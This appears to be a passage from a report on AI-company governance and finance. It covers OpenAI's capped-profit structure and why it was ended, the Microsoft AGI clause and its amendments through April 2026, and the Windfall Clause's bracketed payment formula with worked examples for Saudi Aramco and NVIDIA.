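Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, thought the cap was too high to matter. On 14 July 2019, a few days before Microsoft announced its first investment, Hood emailed colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and was therefore not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The technology news site GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Hood had no obvious reason to play down a limit that would have cost Microsoft money.

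Hood also pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from any capped return. The cap applied only to what Microsoft received as an investor, not to what OpenAI paid it for computing. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, more than two and a half times the $92 billion limit. Microsoft will spend much of that on chips, buildings and electricity, so the two sums are not directly comparable. Still, a company that is both an investor and a supplier can earn a great deal from AGI without coming near its cap. To limit this, the sharing term would have had to cover such contracts too, or at least require OpenAI to pay no more than the market price.

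Other people argued that the cap was too low to attract capital. Venture capital funds lose money on many of their investments and depend on a few enormous successes to make up for it, and a cap limits what they can earn from those successes. A company can outgrow even a cap of 100 times the original investment. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, the first investors' holdings would have grown 100-fold, before dilution, by the time it was raising money at a $300 billion valuation in 2025. Further growth would have added nothing to what they could collect.

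Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different years. In January 2023, OpenAI had a reported valuation of $29 billion, and the limits in Kahn's report added up to about eight times as much, so few investors would have worried about them. By the autumn of 2025, investors were buying existing holdings at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Siegler's *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*. That was well above the combined limits. A capped claim can't be worth more than its cap, so these buyers were probably counting on OpenAI to remove the caps or raise them a great deal.

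### Incentives near the limit

A cap changes which plans investors prefer, mainly when they are close to reaching it. Suppose an investor with a $1 billion cap has already received $900 million, and the company must choose between a cautious plan and a risky one. The cautious plan would certainly pay the investor another $100 million. The risky plan would have an even chance of paying $1 billion, before the cap, or nothing. An ordinary shareholder who cared only about the average return would prefer the risky plan, which is worth $500 million on average. The capped investor can collect only $100 million more, so the risky plan is worth $50 million to them on average, and on the same basis they would prefer the cautious plan's certain $100 million.

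A cap on returns could be useful in a company that builds dangerous technology, because investors who have little left to gain have less reason to press for a hasty release. But an investor who had received nothing so far would weigh such a release as an ordinary shareholder would. OpenAI was losing money throughout the years when it released ChatGPT and began racing its competitors, and its investors were far from their caps, so the caps can have done little to restrain them.

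Investors near a fixed cap also want their money soon, since waiting brings them nothing extra. They may press for payouts when the company would do better to spend the money on research or safety. Under the 20 percent rule, by contrast, an investor who would be content with 10 percent a year gains by waiting, provided the company can eventually pay. Staff who have reached their cap have less reason to stay. An investor who also sells to the company has a reason to take more of the company's gains by charging it higher prices.

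Even with a cap on investors' returns, there is still a temptation to pursue very large profits. Once investors have reached their limits, all further profit goes to the nonprofit, so the board that is supposed to put safety first controls the organisation with the most to gain from growth. Its directors do not keep the money, but they could still persuade themselves that another trillion dollars for good causes justifies a risk.

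### Why OpenAI ended the caps

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace the capped structure with ordinary stock. Altman's main reason was that he expected AGI developers to compete, which would make OpenAI less likely to earn the huge sums the caps were meant to redirect. He also said the new structure would be simpler.

The other reason was money. According to The Daily Upside, the company's leaders argued that AGI is so expensive to develop that only a for-profit company could attract enough investment. OpenAI had raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft despite the caps, but it had come to need larger sums, and investors had gained more power to set conditions.

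Investors in two of OpenAI's funding rounds reportedly had the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if the company did not restructure by certain dates. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could withhold the rest of its contribution to a $40 billion round if OpenAI had not converted by the end of 2025. Siegler doubts that SoftBank would have used this right, because it was buying at a valuation of $300 billion while other holdings were changing hands at $500 billion, an immediate paper gain of two-thirds. But OpenAI could not be sure that SoftBank would go ahead, and it would need to raise money again. Microsoft also had to approve the restructuring.

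Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, argued that the nonprofit would also benefit, because its stake would be worth more the more OpenAI succeeded (Fortune, 2025). Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its first substantial payment, but ordinary shares and a warrant for more let it gain from growth immediately.

Critics of removing the caps focused on the largest possible profits. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025 that ending the caps and OpenAI's commitments about the ownership of AGI would "effectively transfer potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. Lovely questioned Altman's explanation, reasoning that if competition meant OpenAI would never earn trillions, the caps would never take effect and investors would lose nothing by keeping them. To Lovely, investors' wish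 to remove the caps suggested that they still thought enormous profits were possible.

The table uses the order of payment in Kahn's report to give a rough comparison of what the nonprofit would have received under those caps and what it would receive from the 26 percent of ordinary shares it held in October 2025. The comparison leaves out the 20 percent rule, the warrant, later dilution and the caps of investors who joined after January 2023.

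| Total profit ever paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent of shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $1.7 billion | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $65 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $758 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are equal at about $327 billion. Below that, the nonprofit does better with shares, as Taylor suggested, and above it the caps are worth far more. Ten years of 20 percent increases on Microsoft's 2023 investment would reduce the $758 billion in the third row to about $447 billion, still well above $260 billion. Later investors' caps would reduce it further, but the amount is hard to estimate without their contracts.

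Lovely's argument is correct about ordinary outcomes. At $300 billion of total profit, investors receive only slightly more with the caps than without them. But an unlikely outcome can still account for most of an investment's value. If there is a 95 percent chance that OpenAI pays out $300 billion in total and a 5 percent chance that it pays out $10 trillion, investors and employees would receive an average of $235 billion with the caps and $581 billion without them. Removing the caps would reduce the nonprofit's average from $550 billion to $204 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from the $10 trillion outcome.

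So investors could agree with Altman that enormous profits had become unlikely and still have a strong reason to want the caps removed. For the same reason, the nonprofit may have given up a lot even if Altman was right. It gave up little only if the chance of enormous profits was extremely small, and investors who believed that would have had little reason to bargain over the caps.

The best defence of the change is that OpenAI could raise more money, which might make very large profits more likely. In this example, the chance of the $10 trillion outcome would have to rise from 5 percent to about 19 percent for the nonprofit to do as well as it would have under the caps. That is a lot to expect from a change of legal structure, but it isn't impossible if the alternative was running out of money. OpenAI has not published a calculation of this kind. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law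 professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) argues that the leading AI companies, whatever structure they choose, end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. OpenAI's decision fits that description, although directors who sincerely believed that the mission needed the capital could have made the same decision.

Microsoft gained from the exchange. Its stake in the new company was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, according to a joint announcement with OpenAI. That was more than the $92 billion it could have collected over the whole life of its investment under the original caps, and the new shares had no cap. The one remaining cap between the two companies is an overall limit on OpenAI's revenue-share payments, reported by China Daily (2026). It benefits OpenAI and its shareholders, and money above the cap does not automatically go to the nonprofit.

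## Contract terms that change when AGI is declared

OpenAI's caps limited how much money Microsoft could receive as an investor, while the AGI clause limited which of OpenAI's technology it could use and sell. The clause was meant to keep AGI, the most valuable product OpenAI might ever make, under the nonprofit's control, even though Microsoft was paying for much of the research. The two companies reportedly added a second test in 2023, brought in outside experts in 2025 and dropped the clause in April 2026.

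### The 2019 licence

OpenAI needed income to pay for computing but did not want to become a product company. When it announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. In 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3.

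OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft remained secret until it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. It uses almost the same definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Because the contract refers to "a system" rather than "systems", a literal reading would require one system to do most kinds of work and would exclude a collection of specialist systems, though a court might not give the singular that much weight.

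OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft would then keep its licence to older technology but have no right to the new system. As an investor, it could still collect profits up to its cap. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine joked, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI's board might send the investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to running a superintelligence for humanity. The cap and the AGI clause together would have allowed roughly that.

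Losing access after a declaration would have hurt Microsoft badly, because it would have had to keep selling products built on older models while OpenAI offered customers something much better. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that the company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by letting it develop Microsoft's core technology, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had also diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

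### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the most they could ever claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have had to meet both. The Information took the wording from documents that OpenAI had given investors, so the evidence for this condition is weaker than for the 2019 definition.

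The sum is close to $92 billion, the total of Microsoft's three caps. The condition therefore probably protected Microsoft, which would keep its claim to new technology until OpenAI was able to pay it everything it was owed. If the condition followed the caps, the required sum would have risen with them. If only the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach $149 billion after five increases and the three caps would total $181 billion, so a system that met the condition at the start could fail it five years later.

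The reported wording required a system to be able to earn $100 billion in profit, so OpenAI could have met the condition before earning any of the money, though many news reports shortened it to "AGI means $100 billion in profit". To judge whether a system qualified, somebody would have had to forecast its sales, its running costs and its competitors' prices. The same system might be able to earn $100 billion for a monopolist but only a tenth of that in a crowded market.

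The reported wording also sets no time limit for earning the $100 billion. A successful company could earn that much from ordinary software over twenty years, at $5 billion a year, but only one of the most profitable companies in the world could earn it in two. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time of the report and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

### The expert panel of October 2025

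The clause became a serious problem when OpenAI wanted to change its structure. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, pressed to remove the clause. Windows Central notes that Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith but might have spent a long time in court.

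The companies kept the clause in their agreement of October 2025 but made a declaration less damaging to Microsoft. OpenAI (2025) listed the new terms:

- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.
- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through an API (a connection between programs), would last until AGI.
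- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

The research rights covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. They did not cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Microsoft could keep using those under its longer-lasting rights. After verification, Microsoft would still receive finished models, but OpenAI would no longer have to explain how it made new ones. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what leading models required at the time.

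According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft won significant concessions, the largest being access to post-AGI models. That access reversed the central idea of the 2019 licence. OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies and no longer had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing.

Under the announced terms, the panel could reject a false declaration of AGI, but it could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI built AGI and said nothing, no one, including Microsoft, could ask the panel to confirm it. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose and pay its members, or whether the losing side could appeal. Two months after the agreement, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. His remark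 did not trigger the contractual process, and in February 2026 the companies confirmed that they had not changed their definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it.

### The end of the clause

Two months later the companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap, according to Microsoft (2026). Reuters had reported the percentage as about 20. The companies did not disclose the cap, but The Information reported that it was $38 billion, a figure Outlook Business attributes to one person familiar with the arrangement. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

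Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, interpret the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. GeekWire also reports that the companies removed the clause. The companies did not announce what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods.

| Terms | Trigger | OpenAI gains | Microsoft loses | Microsoft keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
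| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides it has AGI | Sole commercial rights to AGI | Any claim to use the new system | Older technology; profits up to its cap |
| 2023, as reported | The same, and systems able to earn about $100 billion | Sole commercial rights to AGI | Any claim to use the new system | Older technology; profits up to its cap, which OpenAI should now be able to pay |
| October 2025 | Panel verifies AGI | About 20 percent of its revenue; secrecy for new methods; freedom to use other clouds | Revenue share, exclusivity and research rights | Models and products through 2032; its shares |
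| October 2025 | 2030 ends without verification | Secrecy for new methods | Research rights | Revenue share and exclusivity; models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anyone declares AGI | Nothing | Nothing | Everything it had the day before |
| April 2026 | Payments reach the cap, or 2030 ends | About 20 percent of its revenue | Revenue share | Models and products through 2032; its shares |

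OpenAI also stopped offering such terms to others. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $35 billion to come later. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money might depend on OpenAI reaching AGI. The public filing describes a "Mandatory Funding Event" that would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days, but the companies blacked out its definition. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the event was something other than AGI. But Altman's statement doesn't quite rule out AGI, because he was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, and this deal could instead require Amazon to pay at that point.

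### Who gained from the April amendment

The value of the April terms to each company depends on when a panel would otherwise have verified AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's revenue is $40 billion in 2026 and grows by $30 billion a year, to $160 billion in 2030. At 20 percent of revenue, Microsoft would receive the following amounts from 2026 through 2030.

| When the panel verifies AGI | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
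| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | $8 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2027 | $22 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2028 | $42 billion | $38 billion |
| Not before the end of 2030 | $100 billion | $38 billion |

In this example, Microsoft gains from the change if verification would have come before about October 2028, and OpenAI gains if it would have come later. OpenAI reaches the cap during 2028, once its revenue since the start of 2026 totals $190 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) also projects that the cap will take effect around 2028. Faster growth would make the cap more valuable to OpenAI.

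OpenAI gave up the AGI clause and Microsoft made concessions on the revenue share, probably because both had concerns other than when AGI would arrive. Altman said in February that AGI was "near-term", and Nadella was openly sceptical. Based on those beliefs alone, OpenAI would have wanted to keep the clause and Microsoft would have had little reason to make concessions. But PitchBook calculates that OpenAI cannot cover its spending from its own income before its infrastructure bills peak unless the payments to Microsoft are limited. OpenAI also hoped to sell shares to the public, and Reuters pointed out how much a disputed trigger could change its finances.

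Microsoft had reason to care about OpenAI's finances too. At the end of 2025 its cloud business had $625 billion of unfulfilled orders, 45 percent of them from OpenAI, according to Foley. OpenAI's orders come to about $281 billion, more than seven times the reported cap on the revenue share, and Microsoft will collect that money only if OpenAI can pay. Microsoft also owns 27 percent of OpenAI, so it recovers part of whatever OpenAI saves. Foley also quotes David Berry, an analyst, who says Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI and working with Anthropic.

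The public had less at stake in the clause by then than in 2019. Under the caps, money that OpenAI no longer owed Microsoft would have gone to the nonprofit once investors reached their limits. With ordinary shares, each extra dollar of profit adds about 26 cents to the value of the Foundation's stake, before tax and later dilution, and most of the rest belongs to other investors and staff. If the panel had verified AGI under the October terms, the other shareholders would have gained far more than the Foundation from the end of the revenue share.

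### A definition on which experts can disagree

"Most economically valuable work" can refer to most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay for. Suppose office work employs 40 percent of workers and accounts for 60 percent of wages. A system that outperforms people at all office work, and at nothing else, would meet this standard if the panel counts wages but not if it counts workers. According to Reuters, a company may also be unable to show what a system can do until customers use it, and laws or ethical objections may slow adoption.

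The meaning of "outperform" is no clearer. The panel would have to decide whether to compare the system with the average worker or the best one, and whether a system that does better work at ten times the cost counts. The value of work also changes as machines take it over. If AI makes translation almost free, translation stops being a large part of the economy, and the work that people still do better remains valuable. If the panel counts only work that is still valuable, AI could keep improving for years without reaching the threshold.

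AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show how well-informed panel members could vote differently on the same evidence. Advanced systems had already passed the average human level in competition mathematics, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Reuters cites. During the year, AI solved famous open problems. One panel member could reasonably argue that such a system outperforms nearly every human at some of the hardest intellectual work, and that easier work must be within its reach.

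Another member could accept every proof and still vote no. Very few people prove theorems for a living, so mathematics hardly counts towards "most" work on any of the three readings. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, which helps in training a model, whereas a manager or a nurse often cannot know for months whether a decision was right. According to Reuters, even Altman admitted in early 2026 that AI was still poor at some things, such as learning.

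The two members agree about what the system can do but disagree about what the contract requires, so more test results would not settle the argument. The drafters could have reduced the problem by specifying a list of occupations, a standard of performance and a maximum cost. But they would have had to choose these terms in 2019, before anyone knew which kinds of work would be easy for AI.

### A judge with an interest in the answer

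Under the 2019 terms, the board that decided whether AGI existed also ran OpenAI, which would benefit from a declaration that it did. Most directors had no financial stake, but they were responsible for an organisation that always needed money. They could also have told themselves that humanity would be better off if OpenAI kept AGI away from Microsoft, which was the purpose of the clause.

By 2025 OpenAI had a financial incentive to declare AGI, since a verified declaration would save it $8 billion a year at $40 billion of annual revenue. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, so it is hard to know how much weight to give either company's opinion. According to The Decoder, Nadella said in early 2025 that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and he proposed growth of 10 percent a year in the world economy as a better test. He may well have believed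 this, but the test would also have suited Microsoft because the world might not pass it for decades.

OpenAI also had reasons to delay. In 2019 Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the investors' money, and an internal OpenAI memo from that year gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, according to GeekWire. A Microsoft executive testified that those rights covered the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI would have been unlikely to get that approval after declaring AGI and cutting Microsoft off. A declaration that the panel rejected would also have embarrassed OpenAI just before it tried to sell shares to the public. Threatening to use the clause in negotiations was therefore more useful to OpenAI than invoking it, and OpenAI traded that threat away in two steps.

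In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a sudden moment but now expected a succession of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as "just one point" among them. The Decoder observed that the contract still attached major rights to a single declaration. If progress is gradual, the date of that declaration is somewhat arbitrary, and the board can choose whichever date suits it.

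### Rights that change overnight

A small disagreement about a system's abilities could decide whether Microsoft kept 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue or none of it, so both companies would have had reason to spend heavily on winning it. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what an early bond covered. If OpenAI and Microsoft had begun a dispute that long in 2027, it would have ended in 2032, the last year of Microsoft's licence.

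Spreading the change over time only partly reduces the incentive to declare AGI early. If the revenue share fell by four percentage points a year after a declaration, OpenAI would still save a full year of payments by declaring a year earlier, although it would receive the savings later. The payment has to change gradually with whatever the parties measure. Suppose the rate falls steadily from 20 percent to zero as annual profit rises from $50 billion to $150 billion, and OpenAI has $400 billion of revenue. A $1 billion error in measuring profit then changes the payment by $0.8 billion. With a single threshold at $100 billion of profit, the same error could determine whether OpenAI owes $80 billion or nothing.

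A gradual formula creates an incentive to shade the figures every year, not only near the threshold, but no single decision has enough at stake to justify a five-year lawsuit. The Windfall Clause uses profit brackets partly for this reason, but a finding that AGI exists is a yes-or-no answer, which is hard to fit into such a formula.

### Five possible triggers

A contract can avoid the word "AGI" and depend instead on something that AGI would probably cause. Many catastrophe bonds, for example, now pay according to wind speed at a named place instead of the insurance industry's losses. Buyers of biotech companies often promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. In both cases, someone outside the deal produces the measurement for their own purposes.

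| Trigger | How easily people can measure it | How a company could manipulate it | Most likely dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding that AGI exists | With difficulty, and no test has general acceptance | By choosing when to declare and what to show the judges | Whether the system meets the definition |
| Profit | Every year, from audited accounts | By moving profit to another year or subsidiary | Which kind of profit counts |
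| Share price | Every trading day once the company is listed | By arranging a private sale at a convenient price | Whether a brief peak counts |
| Profit as a share of world output | Every year, after a delay | By changing its own profit, but hardly the world's output | Which estimate and exchange rates to use |
| Calendar date | With certainty | By moving income to the other side of the date | Almost none |

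People who want to share the gains care about something close to profit, but profit needs a careful definition, as Anthropic's 2026 accounts show. Inflation also lowers the real value of a threshold set in dollars. At 3 percent inflation a year, $100 billion in ten years will buy what about $74 billion buys today. A trigger based on profit can also come late, because a developer that reinvests everything may have very valuable technology and no profit for a long time.

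A share price responds sooner because it reflects what investors expect. But enthusiasm can set off the trigger without AGI, and the price can then collapse. Averaging the price over a year or more would reduce this problem. At a private company, a small sale of shares can set the price, and a friendly buyer could accept one slightly above or below a threshold. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, for example, came from a sale of new shares worth less than 1 percent of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant depends on the share price, so it matters how that price is measured.

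Setting the profit threshold as a share of world output adjusts it for inflation and growth. If AGI made the world economy ten times larger, $100 billion of profit would no longer be exceptional, but a threshold of 1 percent of world output would also rise tenfold. However, economists revise their estimates of output for years, and the total is much larger if they adjust for lower prices in poorer countries than if they use market exchange rates. The contract has to name one published series and specify what happens if its publisher stops producing it. Using Nadella's proposal of 10 percent growth to trigger one company's obligations has a further drawback, because a competitor's AI could cause the growth.

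A date is the easiest trigger to apply and the least connected to AGI. The revenue share ends after 2030 whether or not OpenAI has built a superintelligence. OpenAI can't move the date, but it could reduce the revenue it shares by letting customers postpone payments until 2031, unless the contract counts income when OpenAI earns it. Amazon's contract similarly uses a public event as a trigger. If OpenAI notifies Amazon that it has filed to sell shares to the public, Amazon must buy the rest of the shares it agreed to buy by a set deadline. Amazon's obligation expires at the end of 2028 if no trigger has occurred.

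A deadline can also limit the damage from a vaguer trigger. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's research rights lasted until AGI was verified or through 2030, whichever came first, so a dispute about AGI in January 2030 could have affected at most one more year of access. The revenue share had no announced deadline, so the same dispute would have put every later payment at risk.

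## Pledges to give away a share of very large profits

A company that signs a Windfall Clause promises to donate part of its profit in any year when that profit is very large relative to gross world product (GWP). The payment formula doesn't mention AGI, so nobody has to judge what an AI system can do. An oil company that signed would owe as much as an AI developer with the same profit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Windfall Clause*. Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, liked it but weren't sure that directors could legally pledge so much of their shareholders' money. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalls researching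 the law as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2018 and concluding that directors could. That research grew into the full 2020 proposal. By the time it appeared, O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which had also helped to pay for it.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer their formula as a "proof of concept" and write that they are "not very confident" that companies should adopt a Windfall Clause at all.

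### Six design aims

A company would make the contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public's benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues want the payment formula to meet six aims:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily work out what the company owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy in the year of payment.
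- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to reduce the harms that motivate the pledge, such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality.
- Pre-windfall commitment: the company starts paying small amounts before its profits become enormous.
- Incentive alignment: a company that earns more always keeps more.
- Competitiveness: the company can keep up with rivals that haven't signed.

The small early payments would let the distributor set up its procedures while little money was at stake. A company that had paid for several years would also find it hard to argue that it never meant the pledge to be binding.

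Some of the aims conflict. Higher rates make a pledge more adequate but leave the company less competitive, and every rule that makes the measurement of profit fairer also gives outsiders more to check.

### The windfall function

The windfall function is the formula that sets the payment. Like an income tax, it divides profit into brackets and applies each bracket's rate only to the profit inside that bracket. "Profit" here means income before tax.

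| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP, or 0.9% of profit |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP, or about 18% of profit |
| Above 10% | 50% | About 47% of GWP, if one company's profit equalled the whole world's output |

O'Keefe and colleagues chose a rate of 1 percent for the second bracket because a typical large American company already gives about that much of its profit to charity. The 20 percent rate is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. They count profits above 1 percent of gross world product as a windfall, and they found no company in history that had earned one.

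If a company's profit is *p* percent of GWP, and *p* is between 1 and 10, then

payment = 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of GWP

A company with profits of 2 percent of GWP owes 0.009 percent of GWP on the second bracket (1 percent of 0.9) and 0.2 percent on its profits above that bracket. The total is 0.209 percent of GWP, or about 10 percent of its profits.

The other worked case is set in 2060, close to the date by which AI researchers in one survey thought AI had an even chance of outperforming people at all economically relevant tasks. A company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

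That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, about $428 billion. Divided equally among 10 billion people, it would be about $49 each per year, which could not replace anybody's wages. If profits reached 10 percent of GWP, the payment would be about $485 per person. Whether the formula is adequate therefore depends heavily on whether the money goes to everyone or to the people who need it most.

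The $268 trillion comes from a forecast that may not account for advanced AI. If AI raised world output to $600 trillion, a profit of $5 trillion would be less than 1 percent of that output, and the company would owe only $44 billion, less than a tenth of what it would owe under the forecast. This is how scale-sensitivity should work, but people who had lost their jobs might need just as much help.

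### Why the payment rises smoothly

Suppose GWP is $100 trillion, so the 20 percent rate begins at a profit of $1 trillion. A cruder pledge might require a company to donate 20 percent of its entire profit once it passed $1 trillion. At that point, the amount it owed would jump from $9 billion to $200 billion, and the amount it kept would fall from $991 billion to $800 billion. It would have to earn about $1.24 trillion to keep $991 billion again, so a company expecting a profit between $1 trillion and $1.24 trillion would be tempted to report slightly less than $1 trillion.

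Under a pledge with brackets, the company owes $9 billion when its profit reaches the threshold, and another $0.2 billion on the next $1 billion of profit. It keeps at least half of every extra dollar, however large its profit.

The rate on extra profit still jumps from 1 to 20 percent, which gives the company a reason to move profit between years. If it earned $500 billion one year and $1.5 trillion the next, it would owe $113 billion in total, compared with $18 billion if it earned $1 trillion in each year. Moving $500 billion of profit from the second year to the first would therefore save it $95 billion. Applying the brackets to average profit over several years would remove most of this incentive, though the distributor might then wait longer for its money.

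### Saudi Aramco, Apple and NVIDIA

In 2018 gross world product (GWP) was $85.8 trillion, so a company would have had to earn more than $85.8 billion, or 0.1 percent of GWP, to owe anything. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco did, with $111 billion, or 0.129 percent of GWP. At 1 percent of the excess, it would have owed about $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. Both figures are profits after tax, but the formula uses income before tax, so Aramco would have owed more than this estimate.

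NVIDIA, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has since passed the first threshold. NVIDIA (2026) reported pre-tax income of $84.0 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2025, which was below the threshold even for 2018. Its pre-tax income rose to $141.5 billion the following year, which is above the threshold for any GWP below $141.5 trillion.

NVIDIA's profits have kept growing. Its income before tax was $50.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and, as NVIDIA (2026) reported in August, $141.4 billion in the next two quarters together. For the quarter to 25 October, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. The total for the four quarters is about $269 billion, using operating income for the last one.

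If GWP is $120 trillion, a round figure for 2026, the first threshold is $120 billion and NVIDIA's profit is about 0.22 percent of GWP. NVIDIA would owe 1 percent of the $149 billion above the threshold, or about $1.5 billion. Each $10 trillion added to the estimate of GWP would reduce the payment by $100 million. NVIDIA would owe nothing only if GWP were above $269 trillion, more than three times the 2018 figure.

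A payment of $1.5 billion would be small for NVIDIA, which returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the latest quarter, or more than $2 billion a week. NVIDIA would need an annual profit of $1.2 trillion, about four and a half times its present level, to reach the 20 percent bracket.

The definition of profit already affects how much a company would owe. About $29 billion of the $269 billion came from gains on shares that NVIDIA owns in other companies. Without those gains, NVIDIA would owe about $1.2 billion. If the $29 billion fell in the 20 percent bracket, counting it as profit would add almost $6 billion to the amount owed.

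NVIDIA's profits also raise the question of which companies need to sign. The proposal targets companies that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, but so far NVIDIA, a chip supplier, has earned far more than the developers that buy its chips. If only the developers of leading models had signed, the distributor would have no claim on NVIDIA's profit.

### Variants

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several other ways to calculate or make the payment. The simplest changes are to move the thresholds or to replace the brackets with a rate that rises continuously. A continuous rate would remove the jump at 1 percent of GWP but would be harder for outsiders to follow. They also suggest that a company more likely to earn a windfall could promise a smaller share of it, because its promise is more likely to cost it money. That might help to persuade the leading developers, but the company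 most likely to earn a windfall would then owe the smallest share.

The variant they find especially promising is based on a company's market value instead of its profit. Managers have many legal ways to report a lower profit, but they can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. However, a company may owe money when it has no profits. If the same brackets were applied to OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, with GWP at $120 trillion, OpenAI would owe $20.8 billion a year ($10.8 billion on the second bracket and $10 billion on the third), probably out of money it had just raised from investors. A pledge based on market value would need much higher thresholds, since a company's value is usually many times its annual profit.

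In another variant, the company avoids the shortage of cash by giving new shares. A company with 900 million shares could issue 100 million more to a charity when its profit or market value passed a threshold. The charity would then own 10 percent of the company, and every other holder's fraction would fall by a tenth. The charity would benefit from all later profits, including those in years when a cash pledge would produce nothing, but it would lose most of the gift's value if the share price collapsed before it could sell.

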